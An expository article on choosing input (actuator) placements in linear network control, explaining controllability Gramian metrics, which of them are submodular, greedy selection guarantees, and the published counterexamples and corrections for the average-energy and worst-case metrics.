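# Choosing where to place control inputs: submodularity of controllability Gramian metrics

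## What is being chosen when inputs are placed on a network?

Input placement is a problem in control theory, which studies how outside signals can move a system from one condition to another. Many of the systems people want to steer are networks, such as power grids, gene circuits and groups of people who influence each other's opinions. Engineers call a point where someone can push on the network an input or an actuator. Each one takes money, hardware or attention, so a budget usually covers only a few. The problem of choosing them is actuator selection. The same choice comes up in an institution where software already does part of the work and people can intervene at only a few posts, although it is much less clear that the mathematics fits there than in a power grid.

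The oldest question about a set of inputs is whether it makes the system controllable, meaning that for any two states, some input signal drives the system from the first to the second within a given time. The standard test, which goes back to Rudolf Kalman's work of 1960, gives a yes-or-no answer. A network can pass the test and still need signals far stronger than any real device could supply, as Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues point out in their survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026). Much of the research since the early 2010s has therefore used graded scores, many of them functions of one matrix, the controllability Gramian. For some of these scores, an extra input adds less to the score the more inputs are already in place. This property, called submodularity, lets a very simple selection procedure get provably close to the best choice.

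### The linear model

The usual starting point is a linear differential equation:

ẋ(t) = A x(t) + B u(t)

The state x(t) is a list of n numbers that describes the network at time t, and ẋ(t) is its rate of change. The entry in row i and column j of the n × n dynamics matrix A gives how strongly state j affects the rate of change of state i, so the non-zero entries of A are the links of the network. The vector u(t) holds the external input signals, and the input matrix B has one column b for each input, which lists how strongly that input affects each state. If an input acts on a single node, its column has a single non-zero entry.

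*On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks* (Summers, Cortesi and Lygeros, 2014) applies the model to a simplified European power grid with 74 nodes, each with its own generator. The state has 148 entries, the rotor angle and frequency of every generator. The matrix A describes how the generators swing against one another. The possible inputs are high-voltage direct-current links, which can inject current at both ends.

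A social network fits the same equation. *Output Controllability of a Linear Dynamical System with Sparse Controls* (2020) treats each entry of x as one person's opinion and the matrix A as a record of who is connected to whom. An input is an election candidate, a paid blogger or a marketing agent who tries to move everyone's opinion by influencing a few people directly. In each round of the underlying DeGroot model, people replace their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them. Because time is discrete, sums replace integrals, but the theory is otherwise the same.

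Both readings simplify the real system. The grid equations are nonlinear, and Summers and colleagues linearise them around a normal operating condition. The social reading needs stronger assumptions, since opinions must fit on a numerical scale and the weights people give each other's opinions must stay fixed while someone is trying to change those opinions.

The matrix A is given, so the only decision is what goes into B. There is a finite list of candidate columns b that could be added to B, and a placement S is a set of at most k of them, where k is the budget. Often some inputs are already in place, and if these base inputs make the system controllable on their own, the candidates only have to reduce the energy needed to steer it. Ballotta and colleagues distinguish this problem, in which the candidate columns are fixed, from a related one in which the designer may write any numbers into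 B and wants as few non-zero entries as possible.

### The Gramian and the cost of reaching a state

To compare placements, control theorists ask how much effort they save. The energy of a signal is the integral of its squared size over time. (In a social setting this is a stand-in for effort or spending, and a fairly crude one.) Summers and Lygeros (2013), in *Optimal Sensor and Actuator Placement in Complex Dynamical Networks*, set out the classical problem: among all signals that take the system from rest, x = 0, to a target x at time t, find the one with the least energy. The answer is x′Wₜ⁻¹x, where the prime marks a transpose and

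Wₜ = ∫₀ᵗ e^(Aτ) B B′ e^(A′τ) dτ

is the controllability Gramian for the time span t. The formula is less forbidding than it looks. The matrix exponential e^(Aτ) carries a state forward by τ units of time with no outside signal, so e^(Aτ)b is the place where a brief kick through input b has left the system after a delay τ. The Gramian adds up these after-effects over all delays and all inputs. Where the after-effects pile up along some direction, W is large, its inverse is small, and the system moves that way cheaply. Where they never go, W is zero and no amount of energy will help.

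If A is stable, meaning that every disturbance eventually dies out, the integral settles down as t grows and has a finite limit W. Nobody has to compute the integral to find it, because W also solves the Lyapunov equation

A W + W A′ + B B′ = 0,

which is a system of ordinary linear equations in the entries of W. The derivation takes one line. Differentiating the integrand gives A times the integrand plus the integrand times A′; integrating both sides from zero to infinity leaves −BB′ on one side, since the integrand starts at BB′ and fades to nothing, and AW + WA′ on the other. Because the Gramian can only grow with the time allowed, x′W⁻¹x is a floor: reaching x from rest costs at least that much, whatever the deadline.

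The states that the inputs can reach with at most one unit of energy form an ellipsoid, the set of all x with x′W⁻¹x ≤ 1. Its axes point along the eigenvectors of W, the directions that W scales without turning, and the half-length of each axis is the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue.

The system is not always stable. In the ordinary DeGroot model, each person's weights sum to one, so a shift in the shared opinion never fades and the infinite sum can diverge. The finite-time Gramian still exists, and Summers and colleagues note that their results also apply to it.

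Most of what follows about placement rests on one further fact. Multiplying B by its own transpose gives the sum of bb′ over the columns b of B. Put that sum inside the integral, take it outside again, and each term is the Gramian that a single input would have if it were alone. So, for base inputs with Gramian W₀ and a placement S,

W(S) = W₀ + the sum of W(b) over all b in S.

The Gramian of a set of inputs is the sum of the Gramians of the individual inputs, so a computer can work out one Gramian per candidate in advance and score any placement by adding the Gramians of its inputs. Each W(b) is positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues, so adding it cannot shrink W in any direction. An extra input therefore never increases the energy needed to reach any target.

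The control energy does not add across inputs, because its formula contains the inverse of W. Two inputs that push the state in the same direction provide less benefit together than the sum of their separate benefits, while two that open different directions may complement each other. Inputs interact only through the way a metric depends on the summed matrix.

Additivity holds only if A stays the same whichever candidates are chosen. Suppose a new input comes with a controller that responds to the state by sending u = Kx plus some free signal. The system then evolves under A + bK instead of A, which changes how the effects of all the other inputs spread, so the Gramians computed for the candidates under A no longer apply.

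### Five ways to score a placement

Placements can't be ranked directly by a matrix, so researchers reduce the Gramian W to a single number. Five such metrics are common in the literature, all defined so that higher is better.

- The trace metric, tr W, is the sum of the eigenvalues of W and measures its size over all directions together.
- The log-determinant metric, log det W, grows with the volume of states within reach of one unit of energy, which is proportional to the square root of det W.
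- The rank metric, rank W, counts the independent directions in which the inputs can steer the system at all, at whatever price.
- The average-energy metric, −tr(W⁻¹), follows the mean cost of a random target: over all x at distance one from rest, the least energy averages tr(W⁻¹)/n.
- The worst-case metric is the smallest eigenvalue of W, and one divided by it is the energy needed to go distance one in the hardest direction.

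(Summers and colleagues print an nth root of det W in their volume formula where the square root belongs. The ranking of placements comes out the same either way.)

The log-determinant and average-energy metrics fail when the inputs cannot reach some direction. The determinant is then zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and W has no inverse, so neither metric can be used to distinguish a placement that misses one direction from one that misses fifty. Summers and Kamgarpour (2017), in *Performance guarantees for greedy maximization of non-submodular controllability metrics*, avoid this problem for the average energy by assuming base inputs that already make the system controllable. In the European grid model, Summers and colleagues maximise the rank until the system is controllable and only then switch to log det. Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith's survey *Submodular Optimization with Applications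 to Decision and Control* (2026) scores placements by ½ log det(I + W), where I is the identity matrix. This score is finite for every placement and amounts to assuming base inputs with Gramian I.

All of these metrics except the rank also treat every direction of the state space as equally important, which is rarely what an operator wants. Summers and colleagues address this by replacing W with CWC′, where C is a weighting matrix whose rows pick out the directions that matter.

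### Set functions and diminishing returns

Each metric is a set function f, which assigns a number to every placement S, where a placement is a subset of the candidates. The marginal gain of a candidate b at S is the increase in value from adding b, f(S ∪ {b}) − f(S). How hard the problem is depends on how marginal gains change as the placement grows.

A set function is submodular if the gain from adding an element never grows as the set grows. That is, for every placement S, every larger placement T that contains S, and every candidate b outside T, the gain from adding b to S is at least as large as the gain from adding b to T. If the inequality always runs the other way, the function is supermodular, and if the two gains are always equal, it is modular. Dutta and colleagues illustrate submodularity with sensors that each cover a disc on a map. The value of a set of sensors is the total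 area covered, and a new disc adds less when other discs already overlap it.

A function is submodular only if it satisfies the definition for every pair of nested placements, so one violation disproves submodularity, and checking only some pairs cannot prove it. Many functions are neither submodular nor supermodular.

A set function is modular if each element has a fixed weight and the value of a set is a constant plus the weights of its members. Modular functions are easy to maximize because the best k elements are the k with the largest weights. The trace metric is modular because the trace of a sum of Gramians is the sum of their traces. *The Frequency Response of Networks as Open Systems* (2025) notes that one can therefore check each column of B on its own and keep the columns with the contributions one wants. The log-determinant and rank metrics are submodular. The average-energy and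 worst-case metrics are in general not submodular, according to the classification in Summers and Kamgarpour.

### Why nobody tries every placement

For small problems, a computer can score every placement. There are 480,700 ways to choose 7 inputs from 25 candidates, and Summers and colleagues checked them all in a test on random systems. The European grid has too many possible placements for this. A direct-current link could in principle join any two of the 74 nodes, which makes 2,701 candidates and about 5.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose ten of them. At a billion placements a second, checking them all would take about 180 billion years.

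Greedy selection avoids the search by choosing one candidate at a time. It starts with only the base inputs, if there are any. It computes the marginal gain of every candidate and adds the one with the largest gain, breaking ties arbitrarily. It then recomputes the gains of the remaining candidates, since the first choice may have changed them, and repeats until it has chosen k. It never reverses a choice. Choosing ten links on the European grid this way takes 26,965 evaluations of the metric, which any laptop can handle. With a modular metric, the gains never change, so greedy selection is the same as sorting the candidates by gain and finds the optimum. With a submodular metric that never falls when inputs are added, it achieves at least about 63 per cent of the largest possible improvement.

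### A worked example

A two-state example, small enough to work by hand, shows how far the metrics can disagree. Let A = −½I, so that the two states decay independently. A network with no links is unrepresentative, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. Then e^(Aτ) = e^(−τ/2)I, and the Gramian of a single input b is bb′ times the integral of e^(−τ) from 0 to ∞. That integral equals 1, so each input adds exactly bb′ to W.

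Let the base inputs give W₀ = I, and let the budget cover two of three candidates: b₁ = (2, 0), b₂ = (2, 0) and b₃ = (0, 1). The first two are identical strong pushes on the first state, like two loud channels to the same person. The third is a weak push on the second state. Since b₁ and b₂ each add 4 to the top-left entry of W and b₃ adds 1 to the bottom-right entry, choosing b₁ and b₂ gives a diagonal W with entries 9 and 1, while b₁ and b₃ give 5 and 2. (Choosing b₂ and b₃ is the same as choosing b₁ and b₃.)

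| Quantity | b₁ and b₂ | b₁ and b₃ | Better placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| tr W | 10 | 7 | b₁ and b₂ |
| det W | 9 | 10 | b₁ and b₃ |
| rank W | 2 | 2 | tie |
| smallest eigenvalue of W | 1 | 2 | b₁ and b₃ |
| tr(W⁻¹), lower is better | 1.11 | 0.70 | b₁ and b₃ |

The trace metric selects b₁ and b₂, which uses the whole budget on a direction that would have become easy anyway. Moving the second state by one unit then takes energy 1, the same as before any of the budget was used, whereas with b₁ and b₃ it takes 1/2. The trace is still the right metric for an operator who cares mostly about the first state, where a unit move takes 1/9 with b₁ and b₂ and 1/5 with b₁ and b₃. It is a poor guide for anyone who may need to move the system in either direction.

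A large trace of W allows a low average energy but does not guarantee it, because the traces of W and its inverse are related only by an inequality, tr(W⁻¹) ≥ n²/tr W. With b₁ and b₂, the lower bound is 0.4 and the true value is 1.11. The example therefore also contradicts an early claim by Summers and Lygeros that maximising the trace of W effectively minimises the average energy, which they based on the two traces being inversely related.

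Greedy selection on log det, with natural logarithms, starts at W = I, where log det W = 0. Adding b₁ or b₂ would raise the determinant to 5, a gain of log 5 = 1.61, and adding b₃ would raise it to 2, a gain of 0.69. b₁ and b₂ tie, and in this example the procedure takes b₁. In the second round, b₂ would raise the determinant from 5 to 9, so its gain has dropped to log(9/5) = 0.59. The gain of b₃ is still log(10/5) = 0.69, because b₁ has no effect in the direction b₃ acts on. The procedure therefore takes b₃ and reaches the best placement. Ranking the inputs only once, at the start, would have selected b₁ and b₂ instead.

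The worst-case metric behaves quite differently on the same numbers. With only the base inputs in place, the smallest eigenvalue is 1. Each candidate helps only one state and leaves the other with eigenvalue 1, so all three first-round gains are zero and greedy selection has no basis for choosing among them. Adding b₁ raises the smallest eigenvalue by 1 if b₃ is already in place, but by nothing if b₂ and b₃ both are. Because the gain from b₁ rises and then falls as inputs are added, this metric is neither submodular nor supermodular, even in two dimensions with a diagonal matrix.

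## Which controllability metrics have diminishing returns, and why?

In the worked example, the gain from b₂ on the log-determinant metric fell from 1.61 to 0.59 once b₁ was in place. A proof that such gains never rise must cover every network and every pair of nested placements, and such proofs exist for three of the five metrics. Summers and Lygeros proved the result for the trace. Cortesi, Summers and Lygeros (2014) proved it for the log determinant and the rank in *Submodularity of Energy Related Controllability Metrics*, and Summers and colleagues later put the results into one framework with simpler arguments. All three proofs start from the fact that the Gramian of a placement is W₀ plus the sum of the Gramians of its inputs.

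### The trace: every input has a fixed weight

The trace metric is modular because traces add just as the Gramians do:

tr W(S) = tr W₀ + the sum of tr W(b) over all b in S.

Sorting the candidates by their weights tr W(b) and taking the top k gives the optimum. If a placement of k inputs leaves out one of the top k, it must contain a candidate from further down the list, and swapping the two cannot lower the total. Repeating the swap leads to the top k. Since W(b) has no negative eigenvalues, no weight is negative, so using fewer than k inputs never gives a higher total.

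The weight tr W(b) is the integral over τ of the squared length of e^(Aτ)b, which is the energy of the network's response to a brief impulse through b. Summers and Lygeros connect it to the H₂ norm, a standard engineering measure of how strongly a system responds to an impulse or to random noise. Responses in the same direction add up, as those of b₁ and b₂ did in the example, so Summers and colleagues warn that maximizing the trace can cluster inputs around a few directions that are already easy to control while neglecting the others.

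### The log determinant: sliding from a small placement to a large one

Let S be a placement, T a larger placement that contains it, and b a candidate outside T. Summers and colleagues prove that b adds at least as much to S as to T. They move gradually from the Gramian of S to the Gramian of T and track the gain from b.

Write D = W(T) − W(S). This is the sum of the Gramians of the inputs that are in T but not in S, so it is positive semidefinite. For γ between 0 and 1, let W(γ) = W(S) + γD, which starts at W(S) and ends at W(T). Most of the matrices in between belong to no actual placement, but that does no harm. The gain from b at each point of the path is

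g(γ) = log det(W(γ) + W(b)) − log det W(γ).

The logarithm of a positive number x changes at the rate 1/x. The matrix version of this rule is that log det X changes at the rate tr(X⁻¹ dX/dγ). Both matrices in the formula for g change at the rate D, and so

dg/dγ = tr( [ (W(γ) + W(b))⁻¹ − W(γ)⁻¹ ] D ).

The sign of this expression depends on how inversion affects the order of matrices. For symmetric matrices, P ⪯ Q means Q − P is positive semidefinite, or equivalently, x′Px ≤ x′Qx for every x. Inversion reverses the order of positive numbers. For example, 2 is less than 5, but 1/2 is greater than 1/5. Inversion also reverses the order of positive definite matrices, which are symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues are all positive.

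If P and Q are positive definite and P ⪯ Q, then Q⁻¹ ⪯ P⁻¹. To prove this, let P^(1/2) be the positive definite square root of P. Multiplying P ⪯ Q by P^(−1/2) on the left and right gives I ⪯ M, where M = P^(−1/2) Q P^(−1/2). All eigenvalues of M are therefore at least 1, so those of M⁻¹ are at most 1 and M⁻¹ ⪯ I. Since M⁻¹ = P^(1/2) Q⁻¹ P^(1/2), multiplying M⁻¹ ⪯ I by P^(−1/2) on the left and right gives Q⁻¹ ⪯ P⁻¹. In control terms, this means that an extra input never increases x′W⁻¹x, the energy needed to reach x.

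So the matrix in square brackets, call it N, has no positive eigenvalues. Because D is positive semidefinite, it is a sum of terms dd′ for some vectors d. Each term contributes tr(N dd′) = d′Nd ≤ 0 to the derivative, so the gain g never increases along the path. The path runs from S to T, so the gain from adding b at T is at most the gain from adding it at S, which makes the metric submodular. Adding an input also never lowers the metric, because a larger Gramian has a determinant at least as large. The 63 per cent guarantee for greedy selection requires both properties.

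Raising positive semidefinite matrices to a power between 0 and 1 preserves their order, but squaring them may not, as Olshevsky (2016) stresses in *On (Non)Supermodularity of Average Control Energy*. The derivative of the average-energy metric contains squared inverses. In *Correction to “On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks”*, Summers, Cortesi and Lygeros withdraw the theorem they had based on this derivative but uphold their theorems for the trace, the log determinant and the rank.

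The logarithm also matters, because the determinant by itself shows *increasing* returns. In the example, adding b₃ to the base inputs raises det W from 1 to 2, but adding it when b₁ is already in place raises det W from 5 to 10. The volume of reachable states also shows increasing returns, since it is proportional to the square root of det W. Opening a new direction multiplies the volume, so it adds more when the volume is already large. b₃ adds the same amount both times, 0.69, only on the logarithmic scale. Any guarantee for this metric therefore applies to log det W, where a shortfall of 1 means a volume smaller by a factor of about 1.65.

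### What it means for inputs to overlap

The proof shows that gains shrink without showing how much. For that one can write the gain from b at S exactly, as the sum of log(1 + μ) over the eigenvalues μ of W(S)⁻¹W(b). Since log(1 + μ) is at most μ, the gain is at most the sum of these eigenvalues, which is

tr(W(S)⁻¹W(b)) = ∫ (e^(Aτ)b)′ W(S)⁻¹ (e^(Aτ)b) dτ.

The integrand is the energy that the inputs already in place would need to reach e^(Aτ)b, the state at time τ after an impulse through b. Adding b cannot add much if it leads only to states those inputs can already reach with little energy, but it may add a lot if it leads to states that take them a lot of energy to reach. The log determinant has diminishing returns because each new input reduces the energy needed to reach some states, so later candidates that lead to the same states add less.

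Suppose the two-state network from the worked example, with A = −½I and base Gramian I, has two candidate inputs of length 2 whose directions differ by an angle θ. Either one alone increases the log determinant of the Gramian by log 5 = 1.61. Once one is in place, adding the other increases it by log(5 − 3.2 cos²θ).

| Angle between the inputs | Gain from the second input | Share of what it would gain alone |
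|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.59 | 37% |
| 30° | 0.96 | 59% |
| 45° | 1.22 | 76% |
| 60° | 1.44 | 89% |
| 90° | 1.61 | 100% |

The overlap between two inputs falls fairly quickly as the angle between them increases from 0°. Even an exact duplicate adds some value, because splitting a signal between two identical inputs can use less energy than sending it all through one. An angle of 180° gives the same gain as 0° because the linear model lets every signal be positive or negative. For example, a channel for pushing an opinion up duplicates a channel for pushing the same opinion down.

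In a network with links, the overlap between two inputs depends on their after-effects, so comparing the columns of B can be misleading. Inputs that enter at different nodes may still be nearly redundant if both nodes quickly pass the disturbance to the same neighbours.

### The rank: counting new directions

The directions that an input b can steer on its own form a subspace, the range of W(b). When b joins a placement S, the rank of the Gramian rises only by the dimensions of this subspace that S did not already cover:

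gain of b at S = rank W(b) − dim( range W(S) ∩ range W(b) ).

Adding an input b to the set S raises the rank of the controllability Gramian W(S) by the rank of W(b) minus the dimension of the overlap between the ranges of W(S) and W(b). The rank of W(b) doesn't depend on S. When other inputs are added to S, the new range of W(S) contains the old one, so the overlap never shrinks. The gain from adding b therefore never increases as S grows, which makes the rank submodular.

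In a chain of three nodes where the first affects the second and the second affects the third, an input at the first node steers three independent directions, one at the second steers two, and one at the third steers one. Adding an input at the second node raises the rank by 2 if there are no other inputs, by 1 if the third node already has one, and by 0 if the first node does, because all three directions are then already reachable. Once the first node has an input, no further input raises the rank, so the rank can't be used to choose among the remaining candidates, however weak the steering may still be.

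Both papers that prove this result derive the gain from the identity rank(V₁ + V₂) = rank V₁ + rank V₂ − dim(range V₁ ∩ range V₂), which they state for any two square matrices. But the identity fails for V₁ = I and V₂ = −I, where the left side is 0 and the right side is n. The theorem still holds because Gramians are positive semidefinite, and the identity is true for positive semidefinite matrices.

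If (P + Q)x = 0, then x′Px + x′Qx = 0. Neither term can be negative, so both are zero, which for positive semidefinite matrices means that Px = 0 and Qx = 0. P + Q therefore sends a direction to zero exactly when P and Q both do, a lemma that also appears in *Reconstruction of Signals Drawn from a Gaussian Mixture from Noisy Compressive Measurements* (2013). The range of a symmetric matrix consists of everything perpendicular to the directions it sends to zero, so the range of P + Q is the sum of the two ranges. *Range additivity, shorted operator and the Sherman-Morrison-Woodbury formula* (2014) lists this among the known facts about positive semidefinite matrices in finite dimensions. The identity then follows from the usual formula for the dimension of a sum of subspaces. Inputs never cancel each other as I and −I do, because that cancellation requires negative eigenvalues and an input's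 Gramian has none.

### Scoring only the outcomes that matter

Replacing W with CWC′ restricts the score to the outcomes y = Cx, one for each row of the weighting matrix C. A row might select one generator's frequency or average the opinions of a group. If CWC′ is invertible, y′(CWC′)⁻¹y is the least energy needed to bring the outcomes from rest to y. The final state can be any x that satisfies Cx = y.

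Multiplying by C and C′ preserves sums, so CW(S)C′ is still a base term plus one positive semidefinite term per input, and the proofs carry over almost unchanged. The weighted trace tr(CWC′) is modular for every C, so sorting the inputs is still exactly optimal. The weighted log determinant log det(CWC′) is still submodular if C has full row rank, meaning that no outcome is a linear combination of the others. Otherwise the determinant is zero for every placement. The rank of CWC′, which is the number of independent outcomes the inputs can steer, is also submodular.

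The trace is also quick to compute. Each candidate's weight is b′Mb, where M is the integral of e^(A′τ)C′Ce^(Aτ) over all delays τ. M is the same for every candidate, so solving a single Lyapunov equation, A′M + MA + C′C = 0, is enough to rank thousands of them.

Cortesi et al. and Summers et al. both suggest using a diagonal C to give each state its own relative weight. This works for the trace, but it doesn't change how the log determinant ranks placements unless some weights are zero. If C is square and invertible, det(CWC′) = (det C)² det W, so the weights add the same constant to every placement's score. An operator who maximises the log determinant can therefore change the result by leaving states out, but not by giving some of them ten times the weight of others. An advantage of this property is that measuring rotor angles in degrees instead of radians can't change which placement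 has the largest log determinant, though it can change which has the largest trace.

With only one outcome, CWC′ is a single number. The trace equals that number and log det(CWC′) is its logarithm, so both metrics rank placements the same way. Sorting the candidates by their individual weights is therefore exactly optimal for the log determinant too, even though its gains diminish. This applies, for example, when someone wants to shift only the average opinion in a group.

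### Networks that start out uncontrollable

The proof for the log determinant inverts W(γ) at every point of the path, starting with the Gramian of the smaller placement. Without the base inputs, this is impossible in the worked example. The Gramian of b₁ alone is diagonal with entries 4 and 0, so log det W is minus infinity. The same is true for b₂ alone, b₃ alone, and the empty placement. Every first-round gain would then be minus infinity minus minus infinity, which is undefined, so greedy selection could not start. The trace is still finite here, but it is misleading. It is 8 for b₁ and b₂ together, which never reach the second state, and 5 for b₁ and b₃ together, which reach both.

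Base inputs solve the problem if they make the network controllable, an assumption that Summers, Cortesi and Lygeros state explicitly in their correction. If the base inputs are hardware already installed, this assumption does not worsen the placement, because the operator could not have chosen them differently. A designer who starts from an empty network has to choose them, and Tzoumas, Rahimian and colleagues (2014) object in *Minimal Actuator Placement with Bounds on Control Effort* that choosing some inputs only for controllability and the rest for energy makes the final placement worse.

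Tzoumas and colleagues instead rescale W so that no eigenvalue exceeds ½, add a small multiple of the identity, and score placements by log det(W + εI), with ε > 0. This score is finite for every placement, even the empty one, and is submodular without any assumption about controllability. The same sliding argument proves submodularity with εI in place of W₀, since it requires only that W₀ be positive definite.

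They also show that a small enough ε makes a separate controllability test unnecessary. After the rescaling, and with ε below ½, every eigenvalue of W + εI is less than 1, so every direction contributes a negative amount to the score. A direction that the inputs miss contributes log ε. If the designer requires a score of at least −ω and sets ε below e^(−ω), a single missed direction pushes the score below −ω, so any placement that meets the requirement must make the system controllable.

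The size of ε is a modelling choice that can change which placement scores higher. In the example without base inputs or rescaling, the determinant of W + εI is ε(8 + ε) for b₁ and b₂, and (4 + ε)(1 + ε) for b₁ and b₃. For ε below 4/3, the placement that reaches both states scores higher. Above 4/3, the duplicates score higher, although they leave the second state out of reach. More generally, when ε is large compared with the eigenvalues of W, log det(W + εI) is close to n log ε + (tr W)/ε, so it ranks placements as the trace does. When ε is tiny, each missed direction lowers the score by about log(1/ε), which is 13.8 for ε equal to one millionth, so the metric orders placements almost entirely by the rank of W. Adding the full identity (ε = 1), a common choice, falls somewhere between these extremes, depending on the units of the state.

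Cortesi and colleagues compare candidates by the rank of W first, then switch to log det, as Summers and colleagues do in the European grid model. Many candidates tie on rank, so they compare these by the product of the non-zero eigenvalues of W, which measures volume within the subspace that the inputs can reach. Greedy selection with a vanishingly small ε makes the same choices, except in exact ties, because it also compares ranks first and these products second.

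The product of the non-zero eigenvalues is suitable only for breaking ties, because it can fall when a new input makes another direction controllable. For example, the Gramian of b₁ has diagonal entries 4 and 0, so the product is 4. Adding a weak input (0, 0.1) on the second state changes the entries to 4 and 0.01, and the product drops to 0.04. Summers and colleagues mention the product as an optional metric in its own right for uncontrollable systems, but used that way it would give the improved system a lower score.

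Even when the metric puts rank first, Cortesi and colleagues acknowledge that k greedy steps may not make the system controllable, even if some other set of k inputs would. Making ε small does not fix this when k is fixed, because greedy selection can miss up to about 37 per cent of the largest possible improvement. For a tiny ε, that improvement consists almost entirely of terms of size log(1/ε), one for each direction made controllable, so greedy selection can leave some directions uncontrollable. A designer without base inputs should compute the rank of the finished placement and, if it is below n, either add inputs or accept that some states cannot be reached.

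## Which metrics break the pattern?

The two remaining metrics measure what an operator would be most likely to ask about, which is how much energy an average move takes and how much the hardest move takes. The average-energy metric, −tr(W⁻¹), is not submodular in general, although Cortesi and colleagues published a proof in 2014 that it is, and Summers and colleagues repeated the theorem in a 2016 journal article. Submodularity therefore can't be used to extend the 63 per cent guarantee for greedy selection to average energy.

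### The step that fails

The argument slides along the same path W(γ) from W(S) to W(T) as the proof for the log determinant. At each point, a candidate b saves tr(W(γ)⁻¹) − tr((W(γ) + W(b))⁻¹). With D = W(T) − W(S) as before, this saving changes at the rate

tr( [ (W(γ) + W(b))⁻² − W(γ)⁻² ] D ).

The formula for log det has the same form, but without the squares. The proof rests on the claim that the matrix in brackets has no positive eigenvalues. Adding W(b) makes the Gramian larger and its inverse smaller. If these were positive numbers, the square of the inverse would also be smaller, but this does not always hold for matrices.

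Olshevsky gives a counterexample to the claim that squaring preserves the order of positive definite matrices. Let U have rows (10, 6) and (6, 10), and let V be diagonal with entries 80 and 11. V − U has rows (70, −6) and (−6, 1) and determinant 34, so it is positive definite and V exceeds U. But the bottom-right entry of V² − U² is 121 − 136 = −15, so V² does not exceed U².

The 136 includes a component perpendicular to (0, 1) that does not enter the original comparison. For a symmetric matrix M, x′Mx depends only on the component of Mx along x, while x′M²x is the squared length of Mx. When x = (0, 1), Ux = (6, 10) and Vx = (0, 11). Ux has the smaller component along x, 10 against 11, but the larger squared length, 36 + 100 = 136 against 121.

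Olshevsky pictures each matrix M as the ellipse of all x with x′M⁻¹x ≤ 1. The ellipse of U is tilted by 45 degrees, has half-axes of length 4 and 2, and fits inside the ellipse of V, which reaches 8.9 sideways and 3.3 upwards. Squaring a matrix squares the length of each half-axis, so the ellipse of U² has half-axes 16 and 4, while that of V² reaches 80 sideways and 11 upwards. The tip of the tilted ellipse is now at a height of 16/√2, or about 11.3, and sticks out at the top. (Olshevsky's description of the picture swaps U and V, but his numbers put U inside V.)

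### Five inputs with increasing returns

A broken proof can still belong to a true theorem, so Olshevsky worked backwards from the pair of matrices to a control system. It has two states and A = −½I, as in the worked example, so each input b adds bb′ to the Gramian. The five inputs are approximately:

- input 1: (16, 0)
- input 2: (0, 39.2)
- input 3: (50.6, −30.4)
- input 4: (0, 10.1)
- input 5: (1, 64)

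Adding inputs 3 and 4 to inputs 1 and 2 lowers tr(W⁻¹) by 0.003449. If input 5 is already present, adding the same pair lowers it by 0.003509, about 1.7 per cent more. Submodularity rules this out for pairs as well as single inputs, because the pair can be added one input at a time, and neither step could lower tr(W⁻¹) by more with input 5 present than without it. The exact reductions are 49/14,208 and 82,017,217/23,373,975,296, so readers can check the result by hand.

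Olshevsky remarks that one of the five columns is unnecessary. That column is input 4, because adding input 3 alone still reduces tr(W⁻¹) more for the larger placement (by 0.003505) than for the smaller one (by 0.003401). Since tr(W⁻¹) is the energy of a unit move of the first state plus the energy of a unit move of the second, the two energies show where the increase comes from. They are given below in millionths.

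| Unit move | Inputs in place | Before adding input 3 | After | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first state | 1, 2 | 3,906 | 539 | 3,367 |
| first state | 1, 2, 5 | 3,902 | 402 | 3,500 |
| second state | 1, 2 | 651 | 617 | 34 |
| second state | 1, 2, 5 | 178 | 173 | 5 |

Input 3 pushes the first state strongly, but it also pushes the second state in the opposite direction. Moving only the first state therefore requires another input to cancel this side effect. Input 5 has almost no effect on the first state on its own, but it acts strongly on the second, so it can cancel the side effect with little energy. The two inputs are complements because each is more useful when the other is present.

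When A = −½I, no single input controls both states, so some placements have infinite average energy. Olshevsky avoids this by adding a tiny coupling between the states. Every non-empty placement is then controllable, and the energy savings change too little to remove the violation.

The two-state result might depend on the input columns, which Olshevsky chose freely and which push both states in awkward proportions. In many applications, each input acts on one node, so he builds a second system with six states, a stable symmetric A, and six candidate inputs that each act on a single state variable. He extends the original columns to six perpendicular directions and rotates the coordinates so that these directions become the axes. He also makes the two original states decay very fast. Inputs then affect them only briefly, so moving them takes enough energy to dominate the average. In one numerical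 run, adding the same input reduces the average energy by about 250,000 from the smaller placement and 252,000 from the larger. The links in A now produce the side effects that the columns of B produced in the two-state system.

### The authors' own correction

Summers and colleagues found the error themselves and learned of Olshevsky's note when they submitted their correction. Their counterexample is a stable five-node network with one candidate input at each node.

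| Inputs in place | tr(W⁻¹) |
|---|---|
| 3, 5 | 515 |
| 2, 3, 5 | 388 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 420 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 226 |

Adding input 2 saves 127 when only inputs 3 and 5 are in place, but 194 when input 4 is there too. The saving grows by 67, or about half, which is a far larger violation than Olshevsky's. The example also fits the setting of the theorem, because inputs 3 and 5 already make the network controllable and can serve as the base inputs. The paper presents the example as strong numerical evidence and not a proof, since it relies on MATLAB or NumPy, and notes that other counterexamples are not hard to generate.

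The same mistake also appeared in work on related problems. The correction lists a paper on network rigidity, a paper on network coherence, and a proposition by Tzoumas and colleagues about the trace of (W + εI)⁻¹. Olshevsky's six-state system also contradicts that proposition, but the submodularity of log det(W + εI) does not depend on it. Shames and Summers (2020) withdrew part of the rigidity theorem in *Correction*.

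The coherence paper studies how to choose new links for a network whose nodes keep averaging their values with their neighbours while random noise disturbs them. The noise keeps the values spread around their common average, and this spread is proportional to the trace of the pseudo-inverse of the network's Laplacian matrix. In *Correction to “Topology design for optimal network coherence”*, Summers, Shames and colleagues consider five nodes in a row, with an extra link between nodes 2 and 4. Linking nodes 1 and 3 lowers the trace by 0.617, but by 0.660 if nodes 3 and 5 are already linked. The procedure for choosing links may still choose well, but it no longer has the guarantee that the withdrawn theorem provided.

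### The worst-case metric

Nobody had to withdraw a theorem about the smallest eigenvalue. Cortesi and colleagues showed in 2014 that it is not submodular, with a network of three states that obey

ẋ₁ = −8x₁ − 2x₃, ẋ₂ = −2x₂ − 8x₃, ẋ₃ = 7x₁ − 3x₃,

and one candidate input at each state. Adding input 3 when only input 2 is in place raises the smallest eigenvalue of W by 0.001. If input 1 is there too, the gain is 0.033, over thirty times as much.

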